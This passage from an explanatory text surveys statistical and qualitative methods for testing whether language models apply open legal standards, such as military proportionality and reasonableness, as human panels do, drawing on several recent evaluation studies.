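The margin ε represents the savings from using a model instead of a person. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for online crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. Suppose that over 100 cases the model alone wins 15, the officer alone wins 20 and both win the other 65, so the model wins 80% in total and the officer wins 85%. The model beats this officer with the expert margin of 0.2 (p ≈ 0.006 before the correction for multiple tests), but not with a margin of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.2).

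The test is therefore most lenient when the model is compared with experts. That makes sense for someone who needs thousands of labels on a limited budget, but it is harder to justify for decisions about lives or liberty, where saving money does not adequately excuse a worse decision. A tester in these fields should base ε on how much worse than an officer the model can acceptably be.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models of the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 generation. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some way of prompting it. But results varied within a single task. When the models assessed photographs of skin lesions, they passed on features involving colour but struggled with those involving shape, such as asymmetry. A model might likewise match officers in judging the military value of a target but not the harm to civilians, so a tester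 should run the test separately on each part of the judgment.

### Replacing one person and measuring agreement

Another way to compare a model with a panel is to put the model on it and see whether the members' agreement changes. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, call their version the *Statistical Turing Test*. They measure the panel's agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, then recalculate it with the model's ratings in place of one person's, repeating this for each person. To see how much the results depend on the choice of items, they redo the calculation hundreds of times on items drawn at random with repeats allowed, a method called a *bootstrap*.

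The model passes if including it in the panel doesn't raise or lower average agreement by much. The permitted change is a fraction of the difference between the agreement levels of two separate groups of people who rated the same items.

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on film ratings and on the truthfulness of political statements about COVID-19:

| | Films | Political statements |
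|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Agreement among people | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Agreement with the model replacing one person | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Agreement with random ratings replacing one person | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Result for the model | Pass (p = 0.004) | Fail (p = 0.155) |

He and colleagues partly explain the failure by noting that the model avoided "true" and "false" and stayed near the middle of the scale, whereas people used strong labels more freely. A comparison of distributions would show this difference directly, but the agreement figures barely reflect it. Average agreement was almost the same with the model as without it, and even random ratings lowered it by only 0.008, because replacing one person out of 43 has little effect. The model failed because results varied widely between resamples and the permitted difference was small.

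The p-values need caution too. The formula treats the number of resamples as the amount of data, even though resampling adds no new human judgments. On the film ratings, the p-values tended to fall as He and colleagues ran more resamples.

### AltRA-Test

Both of these tests require the same people to rate every item, which is hard to arrange with busy officers. *AltRA-Test*, which Omar and colleagues introduced in November 2026, requires at least three ratings per item, but different people can rate different items. In each of several hundred resamples, the tester draws items at random, picks *k* human ratings for each one, and calculates their agreement. The tester then replaces one of the *k* ratings on each item with the model's and recalculates the agreement.

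AltRA-Test is a *non-inferiority test*, a statistical test that one option is not worse than another by more than a stated margin. A model that increases agreement passes, whereas it could fail the Statistical Turing Test for being too different from a person. The margin is:

ε = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

Here R_h is the agreement among people, so 1 − R_h is their disagreement. The constant c is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the tester will accept, and Omar and colleagues recommend 0.1. The fraction k_c / k adjusts for panel size, because replacing one rating out of ten affects agreement much less than replacing one out of three. The tester chose c for a panel of size k_c.

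Suppose officers have an agreement of 0.40, c is 0.1, and the panel size is 3, which is also the size for which the tester chose c:

ε = 0.1 × (3 / 3) × (1 − 0.40) = 0.06

Human disagreement is 0.60, and the model may raise it by a tenth, to 0.66, so agreement may fall from 0.40 to 0.34. With panels of six, the margin would be 0.03.

The tester recalculates the margin for each resample, and the model passes if agreement falls by less than the margin in at least about 95% of them. The result therefore depends on how much the resamples vary as well as on the average loss. If the average loss is 0.03, a model tested on many cases passes because nearly all the resamples are close to that figure, but a model tested on few cases can fail because its resamples vary more.

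Omar and colleagues first checked the test on simulated annotators, for whom they knew the correct answers. With 200 items and four possible ratings, models that made fewer errors than people passed 98% of the time, and models that made more errors passed less than 5% of the time. With 100 items, the better models still passed 88% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, the better models passed only 82% of the time, even with 200 items. A tester who wants to use this method on strikes therefore needs at least 100 different cases, and four versions of one case would be too few.

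Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every type of data, which left 201 pairs of a model and a dataset. Models passed in 71 of these pairs (35%) when told to reason step by step. Counting the best of up to five prompting methods for each pair raised the number to 95 (47%). The higher figure is somewhat inflated, because several attempts give a model more chances to pass by luck. Someone who plans to use one particular prompt should test that prompt.

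Every model passed at judging how many stars a restaurant reviewer had given, but none passed at rating how persuasive an argument was. The dataset closest to a reasonableness standard contains moral judgments about real-life anecdotes, and agreement among people on it was 0.38. Replacing one person with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.45, while replacing one with Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open model, lowered it to 0.10.

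One image dataset had known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's results. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer and people usually find it, but weaker evidence that it works for standards without one.

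### When people barely agree

The margin grows as people disagree more, so if they hardly agree, a model can pass by guessing. Omar and colleagues simulated a model that gave random ratings. It never passed when agreement among people was above 0.1, but it passed in 6% to 12% of runs when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when it was below 0.05. They therefore recommend using AltRA-Test only where human agreement is at least about 0.2.

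For completeness, Omar and colleagues include five datasets that fall below that level among their own 20. These five account for 39 of the 201 pairs. The political statements that He and colleagues used had an agreement of 0.098, so they would also be unsuitable.

Alpha can easily fall below the 0.2 limit on borderline legal cases. Suppose officers split 60–40 on every yes-or-no case, leaning towards "excessive" in half the cases and "not excessive" in the other half. Two officers will then agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so alpha is only about 0.04. To reach 0.2, they would have to split about 72–28.

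Adding clear cases raises the agreement but does not solve the problem. Suppose half the strikes are clear, with every officer agreeing, and half split 60–40 as before. Agreement among officers is then 0.52, well above the recommended minimum, and the margin with panels of three is 0.048. A model that answers every clear case correctly and tosses a coin on the rest lowers agreement by only 0.013, to about 0.507. That is well within the margin, so with enough cases this model would pass comfortably.

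A model can pass a test that mixes clear and borderline cases because of the clear cases alone. The tester should not use AltRA-Test on the borderline cases if agreement on those cases alone is below 0.2. Comparing distributions can still show whether the model predicts how officers split.

### Minority views

A model can pass these tests while ignoring everyone outside the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the score counts matching answers, the best possible model in their test always gives the majority's answer. If 35 officers on a panel put their soldiers' lives first and 25 put civilians first, a model that always sided with the 35 could get a perfect score.

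Omar and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated ten annotators split into two groups, each with its own correct answers. Models that followed the larger group often passed. When the larger group dominated the panel, models that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if they made fewer errors than people. That outcome suits a tester who wants the judgment that the panel shares, but not one who wants the model to represent each group's views.

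For that purpose, Omar and colleagues propose a group-wise variant, which runs AltRA-Test separately on each group's ratings and requires the model to pass in all of them. They tried it on 123 people's safety ratings of chatbot conversations, dividing the people into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed on the whole panel with their best prompts: Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. Only Gemma passed in every group. The other three failed among Latino annotators, and Luna also failed in two other groups.

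These failures were narrow. A model that takes 13 tests has more chances to fail one by bad luck, although three models failed in the same group. Latino annotators agreed with one another the most (0.25), so the margin was smallest in that group. Agreement was below 0.2 in several other groups, so a pass means less there.

The group-wise variant requires at least three ratings per case from each group, and the tester must know each rater's group. For the panel of 60 officers from three armies, nationality is easy to record. But officers from the same army may disagree over values, so the tester should ask officers about their general views before they see the cases. Omar and colleagues warn that varied answers alone can't identify a minority, because they may only reflect careless rating.

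They also offer an equivalence variant, in which a model fails if it makes the panel noticeably more uniform. This suits a tester who wants to preserve the variation in people's judgments, but it needs many more cases. In simulations with 300 items, models that made exactly as many errors as people passed only 52% of the time.

### Matching the method to the claim

Response sets are the best way to test whether a model stays within the permissible range. Comparing distributions tests whether its answers vary as people's do. The replacement tests support a narrower claim, that the model agrees with the panel about as well as one of its members does. None of these methods can show that a model responds to the right facts, treats like cases alike or gives adequate reasons.

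| Method | Claim it can support | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | The model gives the most common answer, which is useful on clear cases | Fails defensible answers on borderline cases |
| Response sets | The model's answers are ones the panel would accept | The tester has to choose a cutoff, and the panel may be wrong about the law |
| Script concordance scoring | The model gives answers that are popular with the panel | Rewards always choosing the middle |
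| Distribution comparison | The model's answers, or its estimates, vary as people's do | Needs a large panel, and reproduces its errors |
| Alternative Annotator Test | The model matches the rest of the panel nearly as well as a typical member does | Favours the majority, with the widest margin for experts |
| Statistical Turing Test | Replacing a member with the model leaves agreement about the same | Replacing one member of a large panel has little effect |
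| AltRA-Test | Replacing one rating per case with the model's does not reduce agreement by more than a stated margin | Unsuitable when agreement is below about 0.2, and clear cases can hide poor answers to borderline ones |
| Group-wise AltRA-Test | The same, within each group tested | Needs known groups and at least three ratings per case from each |

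## Tests that need no agreed verdict

Sixty officers who split 31 to 29 over a strike may all agree that it would be harder to justify if it killed more civilians and achieved nothing more. A tester can check a model against that shared view without deciding which side is right. The tester can also check whether the model's answer changes when only irrelevant details change, and whether its reasons address the relevant issues.

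### Sixteen versions of one plan

A *monotonicity test* checks that a judgment never moves the wrong way when the tester makes one relevant fact stronger or weaker. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016), in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, ran such a test on people. They asked 331 Israeli legal experts, half of them Master of Law students, whether a military plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza was proportionate. Each expert read one randomly assigned version out of 16, which combined four goals with four levels of risk to people's rights. In the hardest version to justify, the goal was punishment, the suspects were in a car in an urban area, and the plan did not mention whether soldiers could capture them instead.

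Legal doctrine does not specify how heavily to weigh a better goal against a given harm, so the researchers could not call any level of approval correct. But approval should never fall as the goal improves or the harm shrinks. The table shows how the estimated probability of approval changed at each step. Within each group, every step builds on the one above it.

| | Change to the plan | Change in approval (percentage points) | p-value |
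|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Prevents an attack instead of punishing one | +20.0 | 0.012 |
| | Prevents a more severe attack | −1.2 | 0.986 |
| | Targets more senior terrorists | +7.6 | 0.302 |
| **Harm** | States that capture is not feasible | +13.6 | 0.10 |
| | Moves the car out of the urban area | +23.7 | 0.002 |
| | Replaces the car with a motorcycle, which is less likely to carry bystanders | +1.9 | 0.476 |

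Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues describe both trends as monotonic, although approval fell by 1.2 points when the plan was meant to prevent a more severe attack. With only about 80 people per goal, a drop that small could easily be due to chance. It is more surprising that approval did not rise, because the operation's value depends heavily on how severe the attack would be. This may be because the plan conveyed severity by mentioning that a similar attack two weeks earlier had killed more civilians, and respondents who thought of rocket fire as random may have learned little from that.

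The respondents' politics mattered more than any single change to the plan. They placed themselves on a scale from right to left, which in Israel largely separates hawks from doves on the Arab-Israeli conflict. The estimated probability of approval was 90.9% for hawks, 78.1% for people in the centre and 52.1% for doves. This is a strong correlation, but it may not be causal, because political views cannot be assigned at random. The researchers found no sign that hawks and doves responded differently to the facts, so the two groups seem to have started from different positions and adjusted in much the same way.

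The experts answered a yes-or-no question on each stage of the public-law test (worthy goal, suitability, necessity and balance) and then rated the plan's overall proportionality. Fewer plans passed when the researchers required a yes at every stage than when they counted only the answer on balance, but this requirement did not make the results more responsive to the facts or less dependent on politics. Instructing a model to work through the stages may therefore make it stricter without improving its judgment.

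### Giving the same test to a model

Each Israeli expert saw one version, so the researchers could only compare group averages. They could not have told from those averages whether a few experts who approved one plan would have rejected a better one. A model can answer all 16 versions in separate conversations, so a tester can check a single judge for this inconsistency.

A tester could easily adapt the strike on the command post in the apartment building by setting the expected civilian deaths at 1, 5, 15 or 25, and having the strike disrupt the enemy's artillery for ten minutes, an hour, six hours or a day. The 16 combinations form 120 pairs. In 84 of these, one version is better on at least one fact and no worse on the other, so a model that approves the worse version must also approve the better one. In the other 36, one version would kill more civilians but disrupt the artillery for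 longer, and the model may decide either way.

The full set is much harder to pass by luck than the four original versions. A model that tossed a coin for each of the four would follow the required order 37.5% of the time, because 6 of the 16 possible sets of answers fit it. With 16 versions, only 70 of the 65,536 possible sets fit the order, or about 0.1%.

A model that approves every strike would also pass, because its answers never move in the wrong direction. The tester should therefore require every model to approve the clearest lawful version and reject the clearest unlawful one. Even then, a model as permissive as the Israeli hawks and one as strict as the doves could both pass, because a monotonicity test checks whether a fact moves the model's answers in the right direction, not whether the model gives that fact the right weight.

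A model can give different answers to the same question, so the tester should run each version many times and compare approval rates. Suppose a model approves a strike expected to kill 5 people in 33 of 50 runs, and one expected to kill 15 in 35 of 50. The difference of 4 percentage points is well within its 95% margin of error of about 18 points, so it is weak evidence of a reversal. A tester who makes dozens of comparisons should also correct for multiple comparisons, because a few will look like reversals by chance.

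The test works only if people agree on which way a fact should push the decision. A target's seniority may be a poor choice of fact, since some leaders are easy to replace. The tester can ask the panel about each fact beforehand and use only those on which nearly everyone agrees. Officers may well agree on which way a fact should push the decision even if they disagree about how many deaths a strike on a radar can justify.

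### The same question, twenty times

The Virginia Supreme Court once removed a judge for settling a child custody dispute with a coin toss. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) compares language models to this judge because chance also affects the models' answers to hard legal questions.

The researchers took 500 US federal appeal court decisions in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model summarised each case in five paragraphs, with new names and the best arguments for both sides. The researchers then asked three other models which party should win, putting each question to each model 20 times. They set the *temperature*, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero. They called a model unstable on a question if any of its 20 answers differed from the rest.

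Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The o1 model, whose temperature users could not lower, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions the researchers gave it. A question counts as unstable whether the runs split 19 to 1 or 10 to 10, and for GPT-4o and Gemini many of the splits were lopsided. The models are also old. But a losing party who learned that the model would have decided the other way in six runs out of twenty would have good reason to complain.

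A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. In each pair, the model had weighed the arguments differently. One case depended on whether a limit on commercial speech went further than necessary, and the models upheld the limit or struck it down according to how they answered that question. All these answers might fall within the permissible range, so a range test could miss the inconsistency.

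Instability does not reliably identify borderline cases either. All three models were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions, and about 11 or 12 would be expected if each model's instability were independent of the others'. Most of the instability therefore came from the particular model rather than the difficulty of the case, so a tester still needs people to find the cases on which competent judges disagree.

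Both the number and the timing of repeat runs matter. If a model gives its less common answer 5% of the time, a tester has about a 64% chance of seeing it in 20 runs, but only about 23% in five. In preliminary runs for *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a study of how models handle questions that their reference material only partly covers, answers at zero temperature agreed within a day but shifted between days. In one case, nine of ten runs gave the same verdict, but six days later all three new runs gave the opposite verdict. A tester should spread the runs over at least a week or two.

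### Names, wording and order

A model can also give the same verdict every time on one version of a file and still depend on details that have no legal relevance. To detect this, the tester changes the parties' names, rewords the facts or swaps the order of the arguments, and checks whether the verdict changes. Rewording can accidentally change the meaning. If one version calls the people in a building "civilians" and another calls them "residents", a careful reader of the second could infer that some of them are fighters. A few panel members should confirm that both versions mean the same thing.

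*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested newer models on 15 appeals that had divided the human judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Other models wrote arguments of varying quality for each side. Suttle and Lillis also varied the order in which the judging models read the arguments. Order has no bearing on who should win, so a sound judge would reach the same verdict either way.

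A tester cannot simply require the verdict to stay the same when one side's argument improves. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge who can never be persuaded denies the parties a fair hearing, but one who always sides with the better advocate is not exercising independent judgment. A tester can reasonably expect the verdict to change if the new argument identifies a relevant fact or precedent, and to stay the same if it only makes the same point more elegantly.

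*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that irrelevant emotional stories had almost no effect on eight models applying institutional rules. In an additional set of immigration cases, the shift was 0.8 percentage points, and most of it came from a single combination of scenario and model. The study's ambiguous scenarios suggested that this robustness may have a limit. That would make sense, because a standard such as "reasonable" leaves much more room for sympathy to affect the result than a clear rule does. Researchers have also tested the effects of sympathy and precedent by giving models and judges the same cases.

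*Jagged Judges* (2026) offers a good design for a stability test. It runs the same question ten times, then ten more times with a different string of 64 random characters added to the model's instructions each time, and then with two opposing arguments in both orders. The results serve as a baseline for judging other changes. Suppose a model departs from its original verdict in 8% of identical reruns, 9% of reworded cases and 25% of cases with the arguments swapped. Swapping the arguments clearly affects the verdict, while rewording adds almost nothing to the model's ordinary variation.

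The same study then challenges the model's verdict, first with mild doubt, then with a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority and a false claim that everyone else disagrees. The false claim gives the model no good reason to change its verdict, so a model that does so fails the test. A model that changes its verdict after a counterargument may be responding to a good point, and the tester has to read the argument to find out.

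### Discrimination divided by inconsistency

A model that calls every strike excessive never contradicts itself, so a consistency score alone would rank it first. The *Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) ratio* avoids this problem. Psychologists use it to measure expertise in fields where nobody knows the right answers, by combining two things that a good judge should do:

CWS = discrimination between different cases / inconsistency on the same case

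One simple way to calculate it is to divide the variance (a measure of spread) of the judge's average ratings for different cases by the average variance of repeated ratings of the same case. Suppose three judges rate how excessive a strike is from 0 to 10, and see each version twice. In version A, the strike is expected to kill 1 civilian and stop the enemy directing its artillery for a day. In version B, it is expected to kill 25 for the same advantage, and in version D, to kill 25 for only ten minutes' disruption.

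| Judge | Version A | Version B | Version D | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady** | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 9, 10 | 16 | 0.5 | 32 |
| **Erratic** | 1, 5 | 3, 7 | 5, 9 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| **Backwards** | 9, 10 | 5, 6 | 1, 2 | 16 | 0.5 | 32 |

The steady judge's average ratings are 1.5, 5.5 and 9.5, which have a variance of 16. Each pair of repeated ratings has a variance of 0.5, so the ratio is 32. The erratic judge puts the versions in the same order, but its ratio is only 0.5 because its ratings vary more between two readings of one version than between versions.

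The backwards judge rates the worst strike as the most acceptable and gets the same score as the steady judge. A monotonicity test would catch this. A judge who consistently rates strikes by the victims' nationality could also have a very high ratio, and the monotonicity test might miss it. To detect that bias, the tester would have to change the victims' nationality and nothing else.

The ratio has also failed to separate experts from novices. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in scenarios about flying in bad weather. The three groups' ratios did not differ significantly, and flight experience was unrelated to the scores. People with no flight training can also tell that one storm looks worse than another and rate them consistently.

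The ratio is especially hard to use with models because a model can repeat its ratings exactly, which makes its inconsistency zero and leaves the ratio with no finite value. Using reworded versions of the cases as the repeats makes this less likely and measures inconsistency more usefully. The tester should still report discrimination and inconsistency separately, because a model can raise its ratio by giving more extreme ratings without understanding the cases any better.

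### Marking the reasons issue by issue

Reasons are harder to score than verdicts because they can go wrong in many ways. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, break the scoring into small questions. Their dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments. In one, a family claims on an insurance policy after a death. The court must decide whether the death was an accident, which depends on whether it was sudden, fortuitous and external. A language model turned each judgment into a tree of such issues, with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each. A grader then checks whether the tested model mentioned each issue and reached the same conclusion on it as the court.

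The score has a maximum of 10 points:

- **Final order:** 5 points if it matches the court's.
- **Issue coverage:** up to 2 points, in proportion to the issues mentioned.
- **Issue correctness:** up to 3 points, in proportion to the issues on which the model agreed with the court.

Two groups of Korean lawyers used this method to score 44 model responses, and their scores agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 12 models tested, at 5.71.

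The lawyers agreed partly because they had the court's conclusions in front of them. Lee and colleagues excluded cases in which the judge had discretion over the final order, such as the length of a prison sentence. The scoring would not suit those cases, because a response that covers every issue correctly but reaches a different final order earns 5 points, the same as one that mentions no issues and guesses the order correctly.

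A tester can adapt the method to open standards by keeping the list of issues and dropping the points for the final order. For the ban on demonstrations outside a hospital, the list would include whether banning only loudspeakers would be enough. The model would get credit for addressing that question, and would lose credit for its conclusion only if nearly all the panel rejected that conclusion. The list should draw on several experts, or on dissenting opinions as well as the majority's, because one judge may leave out issues that other judges consider important.

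### Free speech cases in Strasbourg

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, come closer to an open standard. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent European Court of Human Rights cases on freedom of expression, and asked it to assess each case and predict whether the court had found a violation. The court considers whether the state interfered with expression, and whether the interference had a legal basis, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. Judging necessity includes judging proportionality.

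The model received either no guidance on how to reason, step-by-step instructions from a legal expert, or the court's own guide, from which it had to work out the steps. Three senior law students compared the results with the court's reasoning in 22 cases:

| Guidance | Thoroughness of the steps (out of 5) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's instructions | 4.45 | 77% |
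| Court's guide | 4.22 | 77% |

The expert's instructions improved the reasoning but not the predictions. Always predicting a violation would also have been right in 77% of the cases. Across all the responses, thoroughness had almost no correlation with correct predictions (r = 0.08). This low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because most thoroughness scores were near the top of the scale and varied little. Still, it suggests that checking whether verdicts are correct cannot replace reading the reasons.

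The model nearly always included the four steps, but its treatment of proportionality was often shallow. One case concerned a restriction on printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner in Turkey. The court accepted the restriction partly because staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages, a practical point the model missed. The model also wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding that the restriction had no proper legal basis, but did not draw that conclusion. A checklist that only recorded whether each step was present would have missed both faults.

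### Do lawyers pick the same passages?

Another way to examine reasons is to find the passages in a case file that justify the outcome. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained LEGAL-BERT, a small language model for legal text, to predict whether the Strasbourg court had found a violation. They used two automatic methods to extract the passages that most influenced its predictions. A legal expert read the extracts from ten cases. With one method, the extracts from nine cases neither supported a violation nor gave enough information to infer one. With the other, this was true of seven.

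Many of the extracts were fragments, such as "stated that, based". A second expert, who chose passages by hand, mostly picked whole paragraphs that formed a coherent story. Yet the more successful automatic method had scored well on a standard measure of whether its passages were enough to reproduce the model's prediction. So the text that drives a prediction can be very different from the text a lawyer would cite. LEGAL-BERT is much simpler than a current chatbot, so the result may not hold for newer models.

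The disagreement in this study is between lawyers and the extraction methods. When four experts practised on extracts from five other cases, they agreed fairly well about which passages supported a violation, with an alpha of 0.73 for one method and 0.53 for the other. But nearly all of those passages were plainly useless, and it is harder to agree on which of several useful passages matter. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) examined that kind of disagreement, with legal experts marking different passages as justifying the outcome of a human rights case. A tester should therefore not fail a model for relying on passages other than those one expert chose, any more than for reaching a different verdict from one officer.

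### When a model marks the reasons

Reading reasons is slow, so testers often give the work to an LLM judge. A Polish experiment shows that this can go badly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the 2025 entrance exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment. The official examiners marked the models' drafts, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

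| Model | Examiners' total (out of 100) | LLM judge's total (out of 100) | Examiners' mark for legal provisions (out of 30) | LLM judge's mark for legal provisions (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| **Claude 4 Sonnet** | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| **Bielik 2.6** | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three failed with the examiners and passed easily with the LLM judge. The large gap was in substance. The marks were much closer on language and style, worth 10 points, where the examiners gave 7, 7 and 3 and the LLM judge gave all three an 8. The drafts read like real judgments, and one examiner said GPT-4.1's "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", but they misapplied the law and in places cited articles that do not exist.

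The examiners knew that machines had written the drafts and may have graded them more harshly as a result. Harsher grading cannot explain a 28-point gap for citing the law, since anyone can look up whether an article exists. The experiment shows that a model can have the correct analysis and still give high marks to a draft that contradicts it. It covers only three drafts and one now-outdated LLM judge, so it does not show how a current model would do.

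LLM judges did better on LEGIT, where they had to answer a narrow question about each issue. The GPT and Gemini models reached an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers, compared with 0.87 between the two groups of lawyers. When Lee and colleagues had models give each response a single score from 0 to 10, with the full court judgment for reference, the models agreed with one another less. Even with the narrow questions, the LLM judge they examined most closely was too lenient, because it accepted legal concepts that only resembled the right one.

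Agreement between LLM judges is not evidence that they are right. On the thoroughness of the reasoning in the Strasbourg cases, three leading models from different companies had an alpha of 0.41 with one another, but each correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the law students' average scores. The students' alpha was 0.09, which Raina and colleagues attribute to how little the scores varied, since the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. An unreliable human average also limits how well any model could match it. The weak correlations therefore do not prove that the models were at fault, but the models clearly shared a way of marking that the students did not.

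Before using an LLM judge, a tester should have at least two experts mark a sample of the same responses. The sample should include some that are well written but legally wrong, such as a polished judgment with an invented statute. If the LLM judge gives those high marks, the tester should not use it to mark the rest.

### Whether the reasons explain the verdict

A model's stated reasons alone do not show how it reached its verdict. GPT-5.4 used an average of about 1,700 to 3,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) of hidden reasoning per Strasbourg case, usually more than it used for its visible answer. OpenAI charges for this reasoning but does not release it. It sometimes provides a summary, but this was often empty. The law students could therefore judge the quality of the written assessment, but not whether it had produced the decision.

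The opposite verdicts that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected also cast doubt on the reasons a model gives for its verdict. If a model can write a sound analysis for either party on the same facts, the analysis cannot fully explain why it chose one party this time.

A tester can check a model's stated reasons by changing the facts in them. Suppose a model rejects a strike and explains that the enemy's backup post would take over within ten minutes. The tester changes ten minutes to a day, leaves the rest of the file alone and runs each version 50 times. If the model rejects the strike about as often as before, that fact probably made little difference, despite the model's explanation. If rejections fall from 45 to 12, the fact clearly affects the model's decision.

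The tester should also change facts that the model's stated reasons leave out, such as the union role in the invented dismissal cases. Over many runs, this can show that a fact influences the model's verdicts, but it cannot show what happened in any one run. That is enough for most tests, but it would not tell a worker why the model dismissed them.

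## Reasonableness: AI models compared with ordinary people

A landlord who wants to carry out repairs usually has to give the tenant reasonable notice. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked people and AI models how many hours that should be. People's answers varied, but nearly every answer from the 26 models was 24 hours.

The study covered 25 quantities. Thirteen came from Tobia's survey of what people call reasonable, and the new ones included how long a 12-year-old can stay home alone and how long the government can detain an immigrant before removal. Of 500 people recruited online, about half said what amount of each quantity was reasonable. The rest said what amount was ideal, so that the researchers could see whether the models' answers leaned towards the ideal. The main tests compared the models only with the people who gave reasonable amounts.

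The models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each model answered every question 20 times, with no memory of its earlier answers. People and models received the same instruction to imagine a legal setting, but the models also had to reply with a number and no reasoning.

### Spread, distribution and direction

Patel and colleagues ran three statistical tests on each question. One of these, the *Brown–Forsythe test*, compares how far answers typically lie from their own group's median. It can detect that one group's answers vary more than the other's even if both groups have a median of 24 hours.

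The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares the whole distributions of human and model answers. At every possible cutoff, it measures the gap between the share of human answers and the share of model answers at or below that cutoff, and the result is the largest of these gaps. For the hourly fee that a charity should pay its lawyers, the largest gap was 75 percentage points.

The Brunner–Munzel test estimates how often a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen person's answer, counting ties as half. For immigrant detention, the estimate was 94%.

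Models' answers differed significantly from people's in spread on 20 of the 25 questions, in overall distribution on 23, and in direction on 19. On 16 questions, they differed significantly in all three. Only two questions showed no significant difference on any test: how long a building project can overrun, and how many inappropriate comments a coworker can make before someone should report them.

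These counts make the models look less like people than they are. With about 500 model answers and more than 200 human answers to most questions, even a small difference can be significant. The tests also treat the answers as independent, although 20 answers from one model may be near copies of each other. On only four questions did one group give the higher answer at least 80% of the time. The medians are easier to interpret:

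| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a defendant waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Minutes a police traffic stop takes | 12 | 15 |
| Months a non-compete clause can restrict a former employee | 6 | 12 |
| Share of profits a car maker spends on additional safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company found liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |

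The models would also let the police track a suspect by GPS without a warrant for twice as long as ordinary people would, with medians of 2 and 1. The paper's text gives these figures in days, but its list of questions uses weeks.

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models track human judgments fairly well and that no median is wildly different from people's. This conclusion is reasonable for traffic stops but hard to accept for detention, where the models allowed nine times as long as people did.

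The researchers also suggest that the models favour governments and companies. The answers in the table fit that description, but others in the study do not. Compared with people, the models tended to give lower figures for the price of a permit to demonstrate in a park, the unexpected costs on a building contract and the acceptable number of data breaches at a technology company. The researchers did not write the questions to test for this bias, and they call the finding preliminary.

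Some of the differences may come from models recalling legal rules. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order, and a California statute presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord. The models' usual answers to the questions about removal and landlord notice match these numbers, although Patel and colleagues think it unlikely that models learned answers to the study's questions the way they learned the minimum age for a senator. An answer that matches a statute may be good legal information but a poor estimate of what ordinary people think.

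### When nearly every answer is the same

The models gave almost uniform answers to several other questions: 5% of profits on safety, $50 for a permit, no data breaches and 12 months for a non-compete clause. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule. Half of the people's permit prices were at least $75 from the human median, while at least half of the models' prices were exactly $50.

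The models' answers were closer together than people's on 13 of the 22 questions for which the paper reports this measure of spread. The two were equal on four, and people's answers were closer together on five, including detention, where the typical distance from the median was 60 days for models and 8 for people. On data breaches, at least half of the people also gave the same answer as each other, so the models' agreement is less remarkable there.

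The researchers pooled the answers from all 26 models, which makes the spread hard to interpret. Suppose one model always allows 30 days of detention and another always allows 180. Their combined answers vary, but someone who consults either model will get the same number every time. To find out whether a model reflects the range of human opinion, a tester should measure each model's spread separately.

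### Whose answers the models resemble

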